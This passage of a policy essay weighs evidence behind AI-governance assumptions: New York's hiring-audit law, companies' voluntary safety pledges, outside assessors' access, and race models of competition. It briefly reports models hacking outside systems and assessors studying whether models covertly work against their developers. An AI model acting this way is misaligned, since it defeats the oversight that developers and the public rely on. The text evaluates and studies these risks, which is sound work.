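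- **Pooled data.** Employers that use the same software may share an audit based on their combined records. An employer that is new to the software doesn't have to contribute any records of its own.
- **Test data.** About 16% of the reports used invented or specially collected data instead of records of real applicants. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, which would produce ratios close to 1 however biased the software was.
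- **The median.** For software that gives scores, auditors compare how often each group scores above the median, but employers often interview far fewer than half of applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but 15 of the top 20 are men. The audit would report a ratio of 1, while an employer that interviewed the top 20 would select women at a third of the men's rate.

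The published audits do not show whether hiring became fairer. Of the 25 reports found from 2023, only 13 could be matched with a report from 2024. Some of the later reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones, and few gave enough detail to show whether the software had changed. The published audits are also a biased sample if employers keep bad results private.

### How the city enforced the law

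The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waits for complaints. In January 2024, NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* reported that the department had received none. This isn't surprising, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software was involved, let alone how much weight the employer gave it.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors who reviewed the same companies found at least 17 possible problems. The state auditors also made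 test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring software never reached the department.

Timko and Schmidt give more detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The 17 possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the company had posted the results properly. One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

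The comparison of one problem with 17 is good evidence that the department checked badly, but much weaker evidence about how many employers broke the law. Nobody has confirmed the 17 possible violations. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the comparison does not cover employers that published none.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But it received so few complaints that it would have seen little evidence whether or not violations were widespread. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the possible violations the state auditors had found.

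The department has generally become more aggressive about enforcement in 2026. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as commissioner in January. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. However, the commissioner's first priorities were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). In the autumn he set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, as The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported. Local Law 144 does not seem to have changed, and no fine under it appears to have become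 public.

### Whether audits reduce discrimination

Better drafting could fix much of this. The city could define covered software by what it does instead of by how much weight employers say they give its output, as Wright and colleagues suggest. It could also inspect employers without waiting for complaints and require auditors to use the employer's own data. Even then, the law would still rely on the untested claim that employers who learn about a bias will reduce it.

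There is little evidence that audits change what employers do. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that other employers had also avoided the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Avoiding the software is a change in conduct, but it may not make hiring fairer, because the recruiters who replace the software can be biased too, as the Joint Research Centre's experiment showed. No study seems to have documented an employer finding bias through one of these audits and then reducing it.

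Supporters of auditing can fairly reply that a weak law doesn't show that auditing doesn't work. Few employers published an audit under Local Law 144, and many of the audits were poor, so the law has hardly tested what a good audit can do.

This defence is right about auditing but less helpful to someone who recommends an audit law. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying shaped the law's definition of covered software, and companies will presumably lobby against broad definitions elsewhere too. A proposal has to work in the form legislators are likely to pass. Supporters should say in advance which features an audit law needs and what result from a law with those features would change their minds, because otherwise they can blame every failure on the drafting.

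Financial auditing is the usual model for such laws, but financial auditors must reach a conclusion about a company's accounts, whereas a bias auditor in New York only has to report the ratios. Both kinds of auditor depend for business on the companies they audit. In accounting, this has led to concern about "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for an auditor who will approve its accounts.

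The most useful experiment on this conflict of interest comes from pollution control. In a 2013 study cited by Wright and colleagues, Esther Duflo and her коллеagues studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Auditors whom the plants chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and checked part of their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

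This is indirect evidence that audits can change conduct when auditors don't depend on the company, and it also matters for proposals to audit frontier model developers. But Gujarat had a legal limit on emissions, so an honest report could get a plant into trouble with the regulator. An honest report under Local Law 144 has no such consequence, so copying Gujarat's way of paying auditors might achieve much less.

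### Comparing employers inside and outside the city

A direct test would measure whether employers treat similar applicants more equally after audits begin. Researchers have long studied discrimination by sending employers pairs of invented applications that are equally strong but carry names suggesting a different sex or race. They could do this before and after an audit law takes effect, both in the city that adopts it and for similar jobs elsewhere. The results might look like this invented example, where the gap is the difference between white and Black applicants in the share who get an interview:

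| Employers | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the city | 4.0 points | 1.5 points | −2.5 |
| Outside the city | 4.0 points | 3.5 points | −0.5 |

The gap also shrank slightly where no law applied, so the estimated effect of the law is a reduction of 2 points, not 2.5.

Such a study would need roughly 200,000 applications to detect a 2-percentage-point effect with 80% power, if about 20% of applications lead to an interview. Sending both applications in a pair to the same employer might halve that number, because the two would tend to succeed or fail together. Researchers can no longer measure how New York employers treated applications before July 2023, so this method suits the next city or state that adopts an audit law.

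For New York, researchers would need employers' own selection data. Large employers and software vendors hold records on far more applicants than any research team could invent, and some may predate the law. Researchers would compare applicants with similar qualifications and would have to deal with the same missing information on race and sex that weakens the audits. They should include every large employer, not just those that published an audit, because employers with good results are more likely to publish. They should also include employers that stopped using the software, because this was one of the law's effects.

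Comparing New York with other cities could understate the effect of audits, because vendors sell the same software across the country. A vendor that fixed a bias after a New York audit would also make hiring fairer in Chicago. Researchers could partly solve this by looking separately at vendors with few or no customers in New York.

The city could make a better comparison itself. Its department can't inspect every employer at once, so it could choose at random which to inspect first. A year later, its new research division could compare hiring at those employers with hiring at employers still awaiting inspection. Auditors could also keep a fixed set of matched applications and run them through each new version of the software. If the software became fairer but the gap in interviews stayed the same, the remaining bias would probably come from how recruiters use the scores or from stages of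 hiring that the audits don't cover.

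## Relying on companies to keep their safety commitments

Local Law 144 gave employers a legal duty, but most safety commitments by AI companies are voluntary. Governments have repeatedly accepted these commitments while they decide whether to legislate. This relies on the empirical assumption that companies will keep the promises they publish.

People who assume that companies will keep their safety commitments usually give one of three reasons. A company that breaks a public promise may lose the trust of customers and staff. One company's good example may put pressure on its rivals. And legislators may step in if promises fail. All three reasons depend on outsiders being able to tell whether a company kept its word, which so far they mostly can't.

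### Three rounds of promises

| Pledge | Companies | Main content | Provision for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15, plus Apple in 2024 | Eight commitments on testing, security and public trust | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 at first | Publish a safety framework with limits on acceptable risk | Outsiders can see whether a framework exists |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 | "Four layers of controls and auditing" | Outside evaluators and independent board oversight |

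At the Seoul summit, companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. Their safety frameworks were due by February 2025. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks that March, so some signatories missed the deadline.

The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord is one page long and refers only vaguely to future laws. The three-page 2023 commitments turned out to be too vague to score without a lot of interpretation.

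### How companies scored on the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The three indicators for protecting model weights, for example, are whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point if these documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes.

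The 16 companies averaged about 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

Scores varied even more between commitments:

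| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and audio | 92.2% | Companies that make neither could still get full marks; the eight that make them averaged 83.9% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Wang and colleagues give the last figure as both 17% and 22.9%, but the scores they report for individual companies imply 17%. Scores on some individual indicators were even lower. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

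The scoring involved a lot of judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Because about half the scores were positive, the scorers would have agreed about half the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.5. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. One asks companies to work on "protecting children", and nobody has specified how much protection is enough.

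### Why a disclosure score is not a compliance score

These scores measure what companies disclosed. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did, so a company that scored zero may have broken its promise or kept it without saying so. Security is the clearest case, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. Suppose that only one in four companies that protect their model weights well says so publicly, and that no company with poor protection claims to protect them well. A score of 17% would then mean that 68% of companies had kept the promise.

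A high score can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps in the right direction even if the company did other things that undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Documents published by 2024 are also weak evidence of later conduct. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that executives at OpenAI, the company with the highest score, dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems in 2026.

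Even a perfect measure of companies' conduct wouldn't show that their promises had changed it. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would presumably have done anyway to attract customers. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the next eight, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were closer to the commitments. To find out what signing changed, researchers would have to compare these companies with similar ones that didn't sign.

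Research has therefore tested whether companies keep their safety promises indirectly, using disclosure as a stand-in for conduct. Disclosure may be a poor stand-in for the most sensitive promises.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The longest series of scores for AI companies, now in its third edition, is designed to measure disclosure. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored developers of large general-purpose models out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models, including the data and computing power behind them and how people use them.

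| Edition | Average score | How the team got the information |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | The team searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 58 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 40.69 | Seven companies wrote their own reports and the team wrote six; new indicators |

Companies probably did become more open, since *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) found gains in all three of its domains: how developers build their models, what the models are like, and how people use them. But some of the rise in scores came from the change in procedure, because companies that fill in a report can supply facts that a search would miss. The scores by themselves therefore don't show that companies opened up and then closed again.

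The fall of 17 points is much harder to interpret because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) used new indicators. A company that disclosed exactly the same things in both years could have received a different score. The first edition had announced that the indicators would change with the technology. This keeps the index relevant, but the averages can't show whether companies became less transparent after 2024. The index's team could fix this by scoring the 2024 reports on the 2025 indicators, or by keeping about 20 questions the same in every edition.

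Scores also depend heavily on the questions. IBM got 95 in the 2025 index, the highest score in any edition, but only 53.3% when scored on the White House commitments using documents from a year earlier. IBM may have improved, but a company can also be very open about its training data and still say nothing about how it protects its weights.

### Promises to pause

A promise to stop developing a model is the most useful one to watch, because keeping it could cost a company a great deal. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set capability levels and the safeguards required at each. According to the original text, as quoted by PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't put the safeguards in place in time.

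Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the most significant update so far. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety targets, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and will grade its own progress on them.

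Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons when it announced the change:

- The capability levels turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest safety requirements alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

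In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

Anthropic kept a promise in the same policy to apply stronger safeguards to models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. It activated them in May 2025, before it was certain that its models had reached the relevant level. Anthropic reports that the policy led it to build better filters for dangerous content, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. This is some evidence that promises can influence the company that makes them and its rivals, though it comes from Anthropic's own account.

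Anthropic said it could introduce those safeguards at reasonable cost, but that the measures at higher levels might be impossible for it to implement alone. So it kept the promise it could afford and withdrew the potentially very expensive one before having to act on it. Nobody can say that Anthropic broke its promise to pause, because the condition for pausing had never clearly been met. But a regulator who had counted on that promise would still have lost the protection, and a study that counted only broken promises would have missed that loss.

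The change also makes it unclear whether Anthropic still honours the promise it made in the Seoul commitments not to develop models above its risk limits. That depends on whether the levels it now recommends to the whole industry count as its own limits.

OpenAI made its terms more flexible too. Under its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, it would continue developing a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was below "critical", the top category. The April 2025 version still required safeguards during the development of models with critical capabilities, but it added that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to do this only after confirming that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The exception makes OpenAI's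 commitment easier to keep but less protective of the public.

### Evidence from codes of ethics and pollution

Two older lines of research bear on whether written promises change behaviour. In 2018, McNamara and colleagues tested whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, affects decisions at work. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about ethical decisions in the workplace, and told some of them to consider the code. The instruction had no observed effect on their decisions compared with a control group.

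The experiment gives reason to doubt that a document alone will change what engineers do, but it is weak evidence about safety frameworks. The developers answered questions about hypothetical situations, and no manager would check whether they followed the code. A framework that names a test, a deadline and the person responsible might work better than general principles. With 168 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

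Voluntary environmental programmes are a closer comparison, because companies in them promise to pollute less than the law allows. A 2024 meta-analysis of 103 studies of 23 such programmes found that whether they worked depended on the conditions. In Responsible Care, one of the best-known failures, US chemical companies agreed to a code of environmental and safety practices, at first with no outside verification and no real penalty for ignoring it. King and Lenox found in 2000 that members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members, which suggests that verification and penalties might be among the conditions that matter.

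Membership may have attracted companies that wanted to deflect criticism of a poor record, so the study doesn't show that joining caused companies to pollute more. But King and Lenox could at least compare members with non-members, because US law required both to report their toxic emissions. Researchers who study AI companies have no equivalent data yet.

### Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

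Three US states have begun to require AI companies to disclose some of the information needed to observe their conduct. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties.

| Law | Duties of large frontier developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
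| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Have an independent audit every year | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

New York's duties apply to developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation can reach \$1 million.

California's SB 53 also turns part of a company's promise into a legal duty. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. The developer can still weaken its promises by changing the framework, but it must publish and explain any major change within 30 days.

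Making promises enforceable might also weaken them, because a company that can be fined for missing its own target has a reason to make the target vague or leave it out. Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through a separate document called the Frontier Compliance Framework, so the promises in its voluntary policy aren't necessarily the ones a state can enforce. There are no data yet on whether frameworks have become vaguer since January 2026, but anyone could check by comparing archived versions.

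Incident reports and whistleblowers mostly reveal failures after they happen. Audits come closest to checking ordinary conduct, but if the company chooses and pays its own auditor, they will have the same problem that Gujarat's pollution auditors had.

### What outside assessors can see

In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

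In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which publishes its own results. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions.

The first reports show both the value and the limits of this access. METR checked the section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that covers the danger that AI could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version of the report would have had much less information.

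Readers can't check METR's work in the same way. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list what it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what it means.

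OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations, each with its own assignment:

| Assessor | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a test of its monitoring |
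| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The time is also limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

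The programme tests a pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". About nine weeks later, none of the four evaluators had access to the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

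OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but not Altman's pledge. That seems right, because the accord asks for outside evaluators without specifying what they must be allowed to see, while Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" is specific enough for people to notice when it is missing.

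Apollo's terms protect it in some ways. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

All these arrangements are voluntary too, so a company could end one after a bad report. As announced, none of OpenAI's four assignments is to check whether the company follows its own published framework. Assessors who study how a model behaves may find serious problems without learning whether the company took the steps it had promised to take before release.

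### Comparing promises with each release

A direct test would take each major model release and compare what the company had promised with what it did. Researchers would first save every promise in force on the day the company started training the model, and again on the day of release. They would turn each promise into a question with a yes-or-no answer, as Wang and colleagues did, and settle the wording before looking at any evidence. The record for one release might look like this invented example:

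| Promise | Did it apply? | What the company did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have outsiders attack the model before release | Yes | Two teams tested it for three weeks | Kept |
| Publish a safety report at release | Yes | Published it 20 days later | Late |
| Improve security if the model passes a hacking threshold | Disputed | Left security unchanged | Unresolved |
| Pause training if safeguards aren't ready | Withdrawn during training | Continued training | Withdrawn |

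The last two rows matter most because a study that left out disputed and withdrawn promises would report that this company had kept one promise and been late with another, which sounds much better than the full record. Researchers should also define "release" in advance. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it published the first safety documentation about three weeks later and explained that the earlier release had been experimental. Whether the documentation was late depends on whether an experimental release counts.

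Two people should fill in each record separately, one using only public documents and the other with an assessor's access. Comparing their answers would show how far disclosure scores can be trusted. If the assessor finds that companies kept 80% of their promises but the public documents confirm only 50%, scores like those of Wang and colleagues are too low. If the figures are reversed, the scores are too high.

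The results should separate promises that are easy to keep from those that delay a release or cost a lot of money. If five companies each had four major releases a year, and 12 promises were checked at each release, there would be 240 records a year, but perhaps only ten would involve the harder promises. Even if companies kept all ten, the true rate at which they keep such promises could be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence), so it would take several years to get a good estimate for the promises that matter most.

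Researchers could test whether the threat of law makes companies keep more of their promises by comparing how often the same companies keep promises that are legally enforceable and promises that aren't. They could use archived documents to score releases from 2024 and 2025, which would give a baseline from before SB 53 took effect. If companies start keeping more of the enforceable promises but not more of the others, the law is probably the reason. Researchers should also track how many promises companies make and how specific they are, because a company can keep all its promises by making only a few vague ones.

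Illinois could have its auditors fill in these records from 2028 if its rules let them see internal documents. Anthropic could have METR do this sooner, since METR already has much of the access it would need.

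## The claim that competition makes companies neglect safety

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, it cited stronger competition as one reason. Many researchers had expected something like this. They argue that a company with close rivals will spend less time and money on safety than it would without them, even if all the rivals would prefer to be more careful.

The claim compares how companies behave with and without competition, so examples of carelessness don't establish it. A company might neglect safety because its managers think the risks are small, in which case it would do so even without rivals.

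### How much rests on the claim

If competition causes the neglect, one company can't fix the problem by slowing down, because it would lose ground to the others. The remedy has to bind all of them. This reasoning is a large part of the case for licensing, an industry-wide pause and a treaty. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new campaign, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

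More modest proposals also rely on the claim. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that AI companies coordinate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) proposes requiring them to insure against catastrophes, partly on the grounds that competition and the struggle to survive push start-ups to take too little care. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is unusually open in calling the idea that racing increases various risks a "central assumption" of its argument.

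Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made one of the most influential statements of the claim in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written at OpenAI. Their argument depends on whoever is first having an advantage, but they accepted that there may not be one, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They described the paper as analysing pessimistic scenarios "instead of offering predictions".

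Some later writers make the claim without that caution. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Askell's work on this problem and states as fact that competitive pressures "systematically undermine safety investments" when speed is decisive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages".

Askell and colleagues point out that antitrust law exists to stop companies from colluding against their customers. If competition doesn't reduce safety, an agreement between companies to slow down could leave customers with higher prices and worse products without any safety benefit.

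### The race model

The race model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$. A high $\mu$ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
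- The team with the highest score, $c - s$, finishes first.
- The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works. The number $e$ is enmity. At $e = 1$, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any capability, not even its own, and one team considers lowering its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But the team would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of $\varepsilon$, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. It has no reason to change its safety level when the two are equal:

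$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or $s = 1$ if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, each team chooses $s = 0.5$, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time and the payoff would double to 0.5, but either team could then gain by cutting a corner.

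The equations for the other cases give these chances of disaster:

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $\mu = 1$, $e = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Less enmity ($e = 0.5$) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill matters more ($\mu = 2$) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does more information about how capable each team is. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

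However, extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 5$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that had no need to neglect safety.

### What follows if safety doesn't cost speed

All these findings depend on the assumption, built into the score $c - s$, that safety slows a team down. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each unit of safety always lowers the score by one unit.

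Suppose instead that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by $k$ units, making the score $c - ks$. This is equivalent to dividing $\mu$ by $k$, and in the first case the safety level becomes $\mu/(ken)$. Halving $k$ in the two-team example raises safety from 0.5 to 1, which eliminates the risk of disaster. If $k$ is zero, or negative because careful work prevents expensive failures, every team chooses complete safety. The number of rivals, their enmity and what they know about each other then don't affect the risk.

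Other models share the assumption. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that teams that ignore safety are faster and have lower costs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reuses the equations of Armstrong and colleagues to study a promise by AI companies to share extreme profits. Agreement among these models therefore adds little evidence. An estimate of $k$ would help, which in practice means estimating how many weeks of lead a company gives up for a given reduction in risk.

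### Models with conditional results

In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms decide how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, summarises the result: the firms race forever if the risk is low, but a high risk rules out racing. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite about information. The disagreement matters for treaties because inspections would reveal rivals' progress to each other.

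Gan's own model has three companies moving from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, while under a common rule they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. If every company published its findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under the rule, since nobody could get ahead.

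Delay doesn't always help in this model. If the danger came only from having powerful systems in use, and arose at a constant rate, slower development would just prolong the exposure.

The large numbers also depend on assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research on new capabilities, and then set the strength of competition to produce that share. The model therefore can't show that competition drives companies this hard. It also holds safety effort fixed, so it models haste rather than neglect of safety.

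### Whether talk of a race creates one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish an actual race from the story that there is one, and warn that both carry risks, such as encouraging developers to cut corners on safety. In the race model, a team that expects its rivals to skimp on safety has a reason to skimp too, even if the rivals had no such plan. Askell and colleagues had a similar worry about their own paper, writing that treating companies as driven only by profit "can be self-fulfilling".

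The idea of an AI race is also useful to opponents of regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the idea in an essay against AI safety regulation. Safety researchers who say that companies are trapped in a race may therefore help people who want those companies to develop AI faster.

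The objection that talk of a race itself makes companies neglect safety is also an empirical assumption, and there is less evidence for it than for the claim that competition does. Companies' use of the race story in lobbying shows that they find it useful, but not that hearing it led any of them to do less testing. A cheap experiment could check this by having all participants play the same game but describing it as a "race" to only half of them.

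### Whether customers and courts reward safety

Competition might also make companies more careful. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools, which make a model do what people want. A model that ignores instructions is a worse product. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. This is some evidence that customers reward a public stand on principle, though few of them could tell how long a company had tested its model.

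Askell and colleagues accept that competition gives AI companies an incentive to neglect safety. Drug companies also profit from being first, and Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason these companies don't race to the bottom is that regulation, liability and customers make them pay for unsafe products. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, many of the harms fall on people who never bought it, and a company can't pay damages greater than its own value. If a company worth \$500 billion caused \$5 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a tenth of it.

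The two sides are probably right about different kinds of safety. Competition should improve the reliability that customers notice every day. It gives companies much less reason to prevent rare catastrophes or harm to people who aren't their customers, which is mostly what treaties and licences are for. Evidence that models have become more obedient therefore doesn't resolve the concern about catastrophes.

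### Reports of shorter testing

The most cited evidence from AI companies is a *Financial Times* report of April 2025. It drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a later and more capable model. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the change "reckless".

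This is fairly good evidence that testing got shorter, but weaker evidence that less effort went into it. If a hundred people tested for one week instead of ten people for 26 weeks, calendar time would fall by 96%, but effort would fall by only 62%, from 260 person-weeks to 100. The sources also complained of fewer resources, so effort probably fell too.

The cause is harder to establish, because the comparison is between two models about two years apart and more than rivalry changed in that time. By 2025, OpenAI had more experience of testing and could automate more of it.

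Companies' own policies come closer to showing that competition is the cause. OpenAI's policy has a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards in response to a rival, which suggests that it expected to face competitive pressure. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives". But a company can also blame a rival for a decision it wanted to make anyway, and the clause is not evidence that OpenAI has adjusted its safeguards.

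### A race game with human players

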